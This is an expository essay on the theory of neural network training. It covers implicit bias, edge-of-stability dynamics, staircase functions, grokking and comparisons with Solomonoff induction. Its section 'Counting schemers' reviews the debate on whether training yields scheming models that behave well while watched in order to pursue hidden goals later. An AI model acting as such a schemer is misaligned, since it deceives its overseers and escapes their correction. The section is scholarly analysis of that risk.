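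An example with a large score u pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^(−u). If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the first pulls about 2.7 times as hard. Once the weights are ten times longer, the scores are 50 and 60, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore come to determine its position.

The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

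The result depends on the optimiser and the loss. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam has a different bias, and that changing one weight at a time leads to a boundary that maximises a different kind of margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the theorem to linear networks of any depth, and reports that it fails for losses that fall too slowly as the score grows.

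A large margin helps to explain generalisation because standard bounds then guarantee a low error on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) sets out. But gradient descent finds the maximum-margin boundary for any labels that a linear classifier can fit, including random ones. The bounds are useful only if the maximum margin is large, which depends on the data.

Less is known about networks with rectifiers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results, including a margin theorem by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Training on the logistic loss pushes such a network towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This result is weaker than the linear theorem because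 a point can satisfy those conditions without having the largest margin.

Deep linear networks also show a bias in the order of learning. Suppose each of several separate parts of the target is learned by its own pair of weights, which start equal and small. If the correct product for one pair is s, then under gradient flow the product u = w₁w₂ obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning the part takes roughly (1/2s) ln(s/u₀) units of time, where u₀ is the starting product. With u₀ = 0.000001, a part with s = 10 takes about 0.8 units, compared with 7 for s = 1. If the strong parts are signal and the weak ones mostly noise, stopping after the network learns the strong parts but before it learns the weak ones gives a better network than training to the end. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and that in linear networks, smaller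 starting weights, greater depth and noisier batches all strengthen this bias towards simplicity.

### Training at the edge of stability

The step size also limits where descent can settle. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is approximately ½hz², where z is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 19, this factor is −0.9, so descent overshoots but still converges. With h = 21 it is −1.1, and the oscillations grow. The oscillations grow whenever h exceeds 2/η, which is the curvature limit mentioned earlier.

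Simon and colleagues recount that when Cohen and colleagues trained ordinary networks on full batches, the largest curvature rose to about this limit, 2/η, and stayed there while the loss continued to fall. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

The curvature stops rising because the oscillations push it down. Suppose the curvature h depends on another weight v, so that the loss is ½h(v)z². The slope of the loss in v is ½h′(v)z², so descent pushes v towards lower curvature more strongly when the oscillation in z is larger. When the curvature drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies away and the curvature can rise again. Cohen and colleagues later predicted the paths of several optimisers on real networks closely by treating each path as smooth descent on the loss with a penalty on curvature. Their work covers full-batch training, and nobody has fully extended it to SGD.

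In the two-weight network, the largest curvature at a perfect solution is w₁² + w₂². With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, but not at (5, 0.2), where it is about 25. Both settings compute the same function, so here the preference for flat minima makes no difference to predictions. In a larger network, the flat minima may compute different functions from the sharp ones, but someone still has to show that those functions are better. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that flatness may be only a proxy for some deeper property of good solutions.

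### Staircase functions

The most precise results about the path concern targets that a network learns in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied functions that depend on a few of d inputs. With inputs of +1 or −1, compare the two targets

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃.

The first is a staircase function, which contains a parity of three bits and two easier terms. The second is that parity alone. The network starts with no information about which three inputs matter or in what order.

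For the parity alone, the gradient's correlation with each of the three relevant inputs starts at about 1/d, because it scales with the product of the random starting weights on the other two, each about 1/√d. With d = 100 inputs, the correlation is about 0.01, and the network must find all three relevant inputs from signals of this size.

The network can start learning the staircase from its first term, x₁, which correlates strongly with the first input, so SGD quickly raises that input's weight. The larger weight strengthens the signal from x₁x₂ about the second input. Once the second weight has grown too, x₁x₂x₃ gives a strong signal about the third.

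The leap of a function measures the hardest stage. Put its terms in the order that introduces new inputs as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, since its last term brings in four new inputs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about

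d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, ignoring logarithms and constants. For 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the parity. Adding x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ cuts the estimate from a million steps to a hundred.

The parity and the staircase would be almost equally easy to learn by exact Bayesian inference. If the form of the target is known, there are 161,700 candidates for the parity and 970,200 for the staircase, and a few dozen examples would be enough to identify either. The staircase takes slightly longer to describe, so a preference for short programs would favour the parity a little. Yet the staircase is about a hundred times easier for SGD to learn.

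In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a target that depended on 14 of its 100 inputs. The target's successive terms introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. The error fell in steps, with a long plateau before each drop, as SGD moved from one saddle point to the next. The conjecture covers all but a few exceptional functions, but the proof covers only Gaussian inputs, a particular class of functions and a two-layer network whose layers train one at a time. The proof of movement between saddles also requires each leap to be at least as large as the one before.

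*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) shows that several passes over the same data let SGD learn some functions of Gaussian inputs that a single pass cannot learn efficiently, and its experiments suggest that reuse creates a larger class of staircases. Ordinary training usually reuses its data, so the leap doesn't exactly predict how much training a real run needs. Even with reuse, learning one part of a target can still make another part easier to learn.

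### Whether a solution has a path leading to it

Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob made a general argument for this view while discussing Lucius Bushnaq's proposal that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction. Vaintrob argued that a network tends towards the most efficient solution it can reach by modifying what it already has, which may not be the most efficient overall. A network can therefore learn an algorithm only if it can build it in stages from an ordinary starting point, with each stage doing something useful.

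Hänni gave the example of the wheel, a simple idea that a person can reach by thinking but that evolution, another local search, has difficulty producing. He suspected that SGD could not find most mathematical concepts directly either, even though they are useful for prediction. Vaintrob gave the example of parity, where training can't find the obvious short solution, but a network that has already learned some language and logic could find a longer one. He expected trained networks to often be more modular than the best solution, because each part can start to help before the others are finished.

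Bushnaq agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal, but replied that local moves can add up to a search that is far from local. A learner's current knowledge affects which data it looks at next and what it tries to fit. Someone designing a car might first solve an easier problem, such as making the wheels turn without an engine, and then return to the original problem from a better starting point. In this way, a learner could acquire habits such as logical reasoning, which then help it reach ideas that its first local steps would not have reached.

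The staircase results support Hänni and Vaintrob on the main point. Vaintrob also made the stronger claim that the solution a true Bayesian prior would favour is not learnable in any interesting real-world setting. The results don't establish this, because they show only that some targets have no easy path, not that the best solutions to ordinary tasks are among them.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to develop a science of training that they call learning mechanics. It would predict the average behaviour of a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss or the largest curvature, much as statistical physics predicts pressure without following every molecule. They think this is feasible because researchers know the exact rule that updates the weights and can record every weight and gradient during training.

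They give five kinds of evidence that this theory is emerging. Researchers can exactly solve simplified cases, such as deep linear networks. Networks become easier to analyse as their width or depth tends to infinity. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as the loss, which falls as a power of model size, data and computation. Theory also explains some of the settings that engineers used to adjust by trial and error. Finally, different networks trained on different tasks often behave in the same way.

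The best practical result is a rule for scaling a network's starting weights and step sizes with its width. With this rule, engineers can find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one.

Some of the evidence Simon and colleagues collect weakens the case that the path decides the solution. In one experiment, a transformer and a convolutional network trained to generate images produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Their loss landscapes must have been quite different, yet they learned almost the same function, which suggests that the data, or some bias common to both networks, largely determined the outcome.

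*Quick Paper Review* finds the paper more convincing that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. The reviewer objects that the field has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that even the main exception, the scaling rule for step sizes, could have come from experiments or a toy model. The reviewer also notes that learning mechanics doesn't try to explain which algorithm a particular network has learned. One commenter took the weak results as a sign that researchers need a theory of data instead. The reviewer replied that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so data can't be the whole answer.

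The criticism about usefulness seems fair, but a gap that Simon and colleagues acknowledge matters more here. Their open problems include whether deep learning minimises some measure of a function's complexity, and how curvature relates to generalisation. So the theory can already predict parts of the optimiser's path, but it doesn't yet explain why the path should end at a function that generalises.

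### Starting from a network that has memorised noise

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether the starting point matters. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network on the result. Then they trained the same network on the original images with the true labels. They trained a second network only on the true labels, starting from ordinary random weights.

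Both networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data. The table gives accuracy on new pictures for an 18-layer image network on CIFAR10, averaged over five runs:

| Training on the true labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
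| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and data augmentation adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The two networks in the first row had the same data, loss and optimiser, and differed only in their starting weights. The network that had memorised random labels moved about a fifth as far, relative to the size of its weights, as the one that started from random weights. It seems to have changed just enough to fit the new labels.

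This is strong evidence against the claim that any search that fits the data finds a good solution. It is weaker evidence against the volume view, because its defenders assume that training starts from random weights, and plain SGD did generalise from there. The experiment rules out the idea that SGD wanders until it reaches a good solution simply because good solutions occupy more volume. Liu and colleagues attribute much of SGD's success to explicit regularisation, which changes the landscape far from any minimum and makes bad solutions easier to leave.

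The kind of noise also matters. In plain SGD, the noise disappears at a perfect fit, because every example then has a zero gradient. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports an experiment in which training began at a global minimum with only 48 per cent accuracy on new images. Plain SGD would have stayed there. When the researchers added random errors to the labels throughout training, SGD moved away and reached an accuracy within 1 percentage point of a normal run's.

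### A hundred copies of BERT

A deliberately bad start is unusual, but ordinary random variation can also lead to different solutions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the final layer.

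On sentences like those in the training data, the 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, made by swapping the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

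These differences spanned 66 points, far too wide a range to be just noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated such noise from 1,000 runs each of two sizes of BERT on another task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated variation in its true accuracy was only 0.21, so most of the variation in its scores was noise. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the models that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lay in separate basins of the loss landscape.

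McCoy and colleagues suggest that the landscape has many minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases. If so, small random differences in training, rather than the training data, determined which minimum each run reached. But a learner that drew at random from an exact Bayesian posterior could also give different answers on each run, if the posterior included both kinds of solution. The experiment would count against the volume view only if the proportions of the two kinds across runs differed from their proportions in the posterior, and nobody could compute the latter for BERT. BERT is also small by current standards, and most of its errors here come from a lack of training examples on which the shortcut fails, so one can't assume that larger models vary as much.

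### Counting schemers

A dispute in AI safety depends on how training chooses among solutions. A scheming model behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later and pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), discuss an argument that training is likely to produce such models. On this argument, a model that does well because it has the intended goal needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since most of them would give it a reason to cooperate for now. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data, and other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

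Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. In the seven-bit experiments of Mingard and colleagues, only about one in 200 billion functions that fit the training inputs gets at least 90 per cent of the other inputs right. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect results close to chance, but the networks did much better on simple targets. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can learn nothing from a count unless we have a reason to think that training is equally likely to produce each of the things counted.

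Hubinger replied that they should have counted programs or settings of the weights, which favours simple functions and so correctly predicts that networks generalise. This answers the objection about memorisation, but it makes the argument for scheming depend on whether schemers take up more of the weight space than models with the intended goal, rather than on the number of possible goals alone. Nobody has measured whether they do. Hubinger suggests they might, because a schemer can have a very simple goal and work out the rest by reasoning. But that reasoning takes extra computation, which training may penalise.

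Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so without better knowledge of how training selects models, we should take the possibility seriously. This version does not assume that every model is equally likely, but it is too vague to support a high probability of scheming.

If the training path determines the solution, even a correct count of weight settings could mislead. Hubinger and Carlsmith each treat this case separately. Much then depends on the order in which a model acquires its goals and its understanding of the training process. A model that learned the intended goal first might have no reason to scheme when it later understood that it was in training. One that had already settled on a different long-term goal might start to cooperate for strategic reasons, and training would then do little to correct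 the goal because the model would already be behaving well. Given the staircase results, it may also matter whether each ingredient of scheming improves performance before the others are in place. Planning and knowledge of the world plainly do, but it is less clear that a long-term goal would help with the short tasks that make up much of training.

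## The case that training approximates Solomonoff induction

Some researchers who liken deep learning to Solomonoff induction mean that gradient descent, as it changes the weights, is in effect searching for a short program that fits the training data. Others mean that the trained network does the induction. Given the start of a sequence, it weighs many possible sources and uses all of them to predict the next symbol. These claims need different evidence, because a network could learn to weigh sources well even if training did not favor short programs.

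### Padded programs and spare weights

Bushnaq's argument that training searches for short programs begins with a universal computer. Suppose that all its programs are 20 bits long and equally probable. Simpler hypotheses are still more probable, without any added preference for short programs, because more of the 20-bit programs implement them. If the computer can carry out a hypothesis after reading only 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2^15, or 32,768, programs implement it. A hypothesis that requires 12 bits has only 2^8, or 256, such programs, so the 5-bit hypothesis is 128 times as probable. The 5-bit hypothesis's share of all the programs is 2^15/2^20 = 2^−5, which is the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to a 5-bit program.

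A network's weights correspond to the bits of a program. A function that needs only some of the weights leaves the others free to vary. For example, when a spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't matter. Simple functions should therefore fill exponentially more of the weight space than complicated ones, as experiments on random networks suggest. Bushnaq adds that the network must be able to passably imitate a universal computer with limited time and memory. He made the argument in slides for a short talk and warned that they oversimplified it.

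*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues that partly supports the claim that training approximates Solomonoff induction. According to the theorem, a disproportionately large region of a wide network's weight space corresponds to functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, but nobody knows whether this bias extends to all short programs.

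Hänni thinks neural networks are better compared to circuits than to programs. A feedforward network, like a circuit, performs a fixed number of operations, whereas a short program can run for a very long time. Some functions therefore have a short program but no small circuit, and a network would need very many weights to compute them. He also regards conditioning a prior on data and updating weights by gradient descent as completely different ways of learning.

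### Bushnaq's error bound

In 2025, Bushnaq turned part of this argument into a theorem in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT* (Goodfire studies the inner workings of neural networks). The theorem concerns a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a region of weight space with volume V and predicts each label by averaging over all the weight settings in that region.

Choose any setting w* and a tolerance ε. Let V_ε be the volume of the settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* for every possible input and label. Then, over n examples,

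Bayesian learner's total log loss ≤ total log loss of w* + nε + log₂(V/V_ε).

The last term is the number of bits needed to locate w* in weight space to the chosen precision. Locating it exactly could take infinitely many bits, because the weights are real numbers.

The proof extends the bound for mixtures from single hypotheses to regions. The learner's probability for the observed labels is an average over the prior, so dropping the terms for settings outside the tolerated region can only lower it. The remaining settings make up a fraction V_ε/V of the prior, and each assigns the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does. The learner's probability is therefore at least (V_ε/V) · 2^(−nε) times that of w*, and taking −log₂ of both sides gives the bound.

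Suppose one part in 2^1000 of the weight space agrees with a good predictor to within 0.001 bits per example. Over 100,000 examples, the Bayesian learner loses at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits more than that predictor, or 0.011 bits per example. The number of weights in the network doesn't appear in this calculation.

The proof allows the inputs to come from different distributions. If a learner sees animals photographed outdoors and then has to classify animals photographed indoors, the bound still covers both. This is an advance on singular learning theory, whose usual theorems assume a fixed distribution and unlimited data. But the bound limits only the total loss. If many of the settings that fit the outdoor pictures rely on grass in the background, the learner can do badly on its first indoor pictures, as long as its total excess loss stays within 1,100 bits.

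The bound also applies to any function with adjustable parameters, including a high-degree polynomial. It can explain networks' good predictions only if good predictors occupy a reasonably large share of their weight space, and nobody has a practical way to measure that share. Bushnaq asks whether log₂(V/V_ε) grows like a constant times log(1/ε), as the learning coefficient would suggest, and whether sampling methods could estimate the constant. He also says he doesn't know why so many real prediction problems have good predictors that run in a feasible time.

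To compare networks with programs, Bushnaq considers a version of Solomonoff induction that limits the programs' length, running time and memory. This learner's loss exceeds that of any program in its list by at most the length of that program's shortest version. He guesses that it would also do nearly as well as Bayesian learning on any network, because a computer can simulate the network using extra bits to describe its architecture.

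The comparison also needs the converse, Bushnaq's second conjecture, that Bayesian learning on a network does nearly as well as any program the bounded computer can run, apart from a penalty for the program's length and for the bits needed to set up a simulation of the computer in the weights. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many cannot simulate such a computer. It might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate one. He expected this ability to be enough, but the proof for transformers was harder than he thought, and he leaves open whether the architecture needs some further property.

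Even a proof of the conjecture would not apply to SGD, because the conjecture concerns a learner that averages over every setting of the weights. The two can perform very differently when the task is to learn the parity of a random subset of 30 bits. Suppose one weight setting in 2^1000 computes the parity almost perfectly. A Bayesian learner would then lose little more than 1,000 bits in total, while guessing loses one bit per example, so within a few thousand examples the Bayesian learner would have to predict far better than chance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with SGD on parities of about this size, and the networks did no better than guessing.

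### A network that finds a rule after memorising

In January 2026 Zach Furman argued more broadly that deep learning is a form of program synthesis. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, like the gates of a logical circuit. He proposes that training searches for simple programs of this kind. He thinks gradient descent may reach the same kind of solution as a search that tries programs one after another, though he does not think it works that way.

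His main evidence is grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. In the best-studied case, a small transformer learns to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets all of these right, while its answers to the other pairs are no better than chance. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand steps.

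In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. A clock face, which adds modulo 12, works in the same way. The number 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°, which add up to 450°, or 90° after a full turn, and 90° is where 3 is. To read off the answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of

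cos(k · 30° · (7 + 8 − c)),

summed over a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 4 scores nearly as high as the right answer 3. Adding k = 5 separates them:

| Candidate | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Wrong answers on the clock score at most 1. The network computes the cosine of a sum using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and researchers can find each of these steps in its weights. The circular arrangement is absent while the network is memorising and appears at about the time it starts to generalise.

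A memorised table of the roughly 3,800 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The trigonometric rule takes far fewer, so in this case training replaced a long description with a short one. But Solomonoff induction would have given the table little weight, because a program for modular addition might take a few hundred bits and would outweigh memorisation after a few dozen examples. The transformer was trained on thousands of examples many times over before it changed its method, and the method it learned is more roundabout than adding and taking the remainder in the ordinary way.

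Furman also acknowledges that weight decay drives the change in this experiment. Once the network fits the training pairs, the training loss has little effect on the weights, but the penalty on large weights continues to change them. Grokking is therefore good evidence that a suitable penalty can lead gradient descent from a lookup table to an algorithm, but weaker evidence that gradient descent favors short programs by itself.

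Furman cites InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, as evidence that such structure also appears in realistic networks. Olah and colleagues traced its connections in 2020 and found that its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. Furman also argues that the hypothesis explains the random-label experiment, because a search for simple programs can generalise only when a short program generates the labels, as is the case for true labels but not random ones. This explanation is reasonable, but any bias towards simple functions would give the same result, whether or not those functions resemble programs.

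### The obstacles Furman admits

Researchers have rarely explained a whole network as cleanly as the one that adds modulo 113. Furman thinks this is because they lack the right tools. He compares them to neuroscientists who study the chip of an old games console by measuring and disabling its transistors. The chip runs programs, but this method does not reveal them. Messy results therefore do not refute the hypothesis. But blaming the tools also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because someone could do the same for a network that contained no program.

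One gap in the argument is the lack of a definition of what it means for a network to contain a program. The function a network computes doesn't determine its program, since a complete table of sums and the trigonometric rule give the same answers for every pair. Furman concludes that the program must depend on the weights. But programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so the weights can change smoothly from those of a network that uses one program to those of a network that uses another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. He hopes that the mathematics behind singular learning theory will supply a definition, because it describes how parts of a network can fade out of use as the weights change.

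The other gap is how training finds short programs. The loss does not measure program length, and even the fastest known versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time. Furman argues that the explanation must lie mainly in the parameter-function map, since training works with many optimisers and the same losses are also used for much worse models. He speculates that gradient descent may reach complex programs through simpler ones that share their parts, building a solution in stages. He grants that this identifies where the mystery lies but does not resolve it. The staircase functions show that descent can work this way, but that it depends on the target having easier parts.

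One commenter who knew the established field of program synthesis objected to Furman's use of the name. That field includes methods that enumerate programs or search a restricted set of them with logical solvers, which is almost the opposite of what Furman meant. Once the terms were clear, the commenter wondered who would disagree that networks search for fairly simple solutions built from parts, since he could not see what else they could be doing. He expected them to find simple solutions but not the simplest, with many separate parts and a good deal of fragile coupling between them, as in evolved organisms.

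Furman replied that many people in machine learning still regard networks as black boxes that fit curves. That may be true, but the exchange points to a weakness in the hypothesis. If it means only that networks often learn reusable parts and tend towards simplicity, the evidence for it is good, but Solomonoff's theorems do not apply. The theorems require every program to have a weight that decreases with its length in a definite way, and none of Furman's evidence measures such weights.

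### Small weights and short programs

For one kind of network, weight decay is precisely linked to program length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and add one position to their working memory each time. They can run for as long as a computation needs and can simulate any computer. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum.

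Among all the looped transformers of any size that compute a function f, the smallest value of the sum of |θᵢ|^p, where the θᵢ are the weights, depends on the Kolmogorov complexity K(f):

smallest Σ|θᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the sum is the quantity that weight decay penalises.

The proof goes in both directions. Every non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the sum, so the left-hand side is at least the number N of non-zero weights. To turn a network into a program, Musat removes the idle neurons and lists the positions and values of the remaining weights. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the program has about N log₂ N bits. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a large matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix, and the rest of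 the network runs the program. Each non-zero weight, set to δ, carries about log₂ K bits, so the network needs only about K/log₂ K of them.

The ratio approaches 1 slowly. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix sizes chosen in the proof require about 375,000. The theorem therefore describes a trend for very complex functions and gives a poor estimate for functions of ordinary size.

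Musat also proves that the network with the lowest possible sum of training loss and penalty compresses the data almost as well as the best single program under a prior of 2^(−K), if the strength of the penalty suits the complexity of the task. This gives a mathematical reason why weight decay might lead to short programs. The result falls short of Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs instead of choosing one.

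The larger limitation is that the theorem covers only the global minimum, not how training would reach it. No algorithm could find that minimum for every function, because its value approximates K(f), which is not computable even to that accuracy. Another limitation is that most networks in use are not looped. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a related result by Jacot that, for residual networks (a common non-looped design), connects a norm of the weights to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. They add that nobody yet knows whether practical optimisers minimise that norm.

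Musat also asked whether random weights favour short programs in looped transformers, as Bushnaq's argument would suggest, and got a partly negative answer. Suppose all the weights are drawn independently from one distribution, which may change as the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost all large networks never produce any output. If it grows without limit, networks with small norms almost never occur. The padding argument might still hold in this second case, since large norms do not rule out simple functions, but the theorem about minimum norms cannot support it.

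### Why low log loss requires weighing the sources

The claim that the finished network does the induction has a firmer starting point, because it follows from the training loss. Language models learn to predict the next token in a text, and their loss on each token is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability they gave it.

Suppose that each training sequence comes from one of many sources. Source i supplies a fraction wᵢ of the sequences and gives the sequence x the probability μᵢ(x). The network never learns which source a sequence came from. Across the whole training set, x then occurs with probability

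ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x),

which is a Bayesian mixture with the fractions as its prior. If the network predicts the next symbol a after x with probability q(a | x), its average loss at that point is

−Σₐ ξ(a | x) log₂ q(a | x) = −Σₐ ξ(a | x) log₂ ξ(a | x) + Σₐ ξ(a | x) log₂ [ξ(a | x) / q(a | x)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals ξ. The lowest loss therefore belongs to the predictor

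q(a | x) = ξ(a | x) = Σᵢ P(i | x) μᵢ(a | x),

where P(i | x) = wᵢ μᵢ(x)/ξ(x) is the posterior probability of source i. This is exact Bayesian prediction.

For instance, a training set based on the three hypotheses from the opening example might contain 16,000 sequences, of which 8,000 consist only of 1s, 4,000 alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and 4,000 are coin tosses. All of the constant sequences begin with two 1s, none of the alternating ones do, and about 1,000 of the random ones do. Of these 9,000 sequences, about 8,500 continue with another 1. A network that minimises log loss must therefore predict a 1 with a probability of 8,500/9,000, or about 94 per cent, which is the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. The network can learn this frequency without representing the three hypotheses.

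A single setting of a network's weights can compute a prediction that averages over many possible sources of the data. As the network reads a new sequence, it can shift its predictions towards the right source without any change to the weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This answers the objection that training returns one model while Solomonoff induction weighs many.

But the prior in this derivation comes from the training data. For a language model, the sources are something like authors, subjects and kinds of document, weighted by how much text each supplies. This prior matches Solomonoff's only if someone designs the training data that way, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did by training networks on the outputs of random programs. The best possible predictor of ordinary text is Bayesian with the prior set by that text, so it may do badly on a sequence generated by a very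 short program if the data contained nothing like it.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches the minimum and that the network can compute the mixture. Real networks fall somewhat short, and Li and Teng's result shows that a network whose average loss is very close to the minimum can still make a large error on a rare source. The loss also doesn't constrain predictions after an opening that never occurs in training. The argument therefore shows which predictor minimizes the loss, but whether a given network learns that predictor has to be tested by experiment.

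### A proof that covers every predictor

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim to have proved that training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-word prediction approximates Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei's proof uses the fact that any predictor can compress text. Arithmetic coding encodes a text x in about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. They build programs that print x from this code, the number of symbols to decode, and a random seed with which the model continues the text. Summing 2^(−program length) over all the seeds gives a quantity they call M̄(x). Since these are only some of the programs that print x, M̄(x) can't exceed Solomonoff's M(x). A lower training loss shortens the code, which raises M̄(x), so they conclude that training brings M̄(x) closer to M(x).

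A quantity that rises towards a limit can still stay far below it, and the proof does not show how small the remaining gap is. The gap can be enormous for a text that has a short program the model fails to detect. Wan and Mei also leave the model's weights out of the programs' lengths by building the model into the universal computer. Including the weights of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would add 112 billion bits. Under the invariance theorem, changing the computer changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but here that constant is larger than the length of almost any text anyone might want to measure.

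Their result about prediction is that

M(next symbol | x) ≈ M̄(next symbol | x) ≈ t²/(4(t + 1)²) · P(next symbol | x),

where t is the length of x. The factor in front of P is the same for every symbol and disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The approximation on the right then means only that a code built from the model leads back to the model's own predictions. The one on the left carries the whole claim, and Wan and Mei assume it. It doesn't follow from M̄ ≤ M, because two low estimates can have almost any ratio.

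The proof also applies to a predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half. Arithmetic coding still works, M̄ is still below M, and the same algebra shows that this predictor approximates Solomonoff induction. The proof therefore can't explain what is special about language models.

Wan and Mei also conclude that when a prompt includes a few worked examples, they should be those on which the model is least confident. They report that this improved the classification of spam, emotions and news compared with choosing the examples on which the model was most confident, and that the gain was largest for smaller models. The advice may well be useful, but one could expect difficult examples to help more without any reference to Solomonoff induction.

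### Short in which language?

A deeper objection to both parts of the likeness is that the length of a program depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend the comparison, illustrate the problem with an unknown function that takes the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits the three points as well and gives f(0) = 9. Altogether 19^16 functions fit, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in equally many of them. Experience with earlier problems cannot settle which function is right either, because generalising from old problems to new ones is itself a learning problem of the same kind.

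In most programming languages, f(x) = x is a shorter program than the cubic function, but it might not be in a language with a single command for the cubic. Any probability distribution can serve as a language if we give more likely strings shorter codes, so every predictor favours short descriptions in some language. The claim that networks prefer short programs therefore means little unless we choose the language before looking at what networks learn.

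A mixture of all computable predictors would avoid choosing among them, but as Sterkenburg points out, Putnam's argument shows that no computable method can compute that mixture. A trained network must therefore use one particular computable code, and we still need to explain why that code suits photographs or text.

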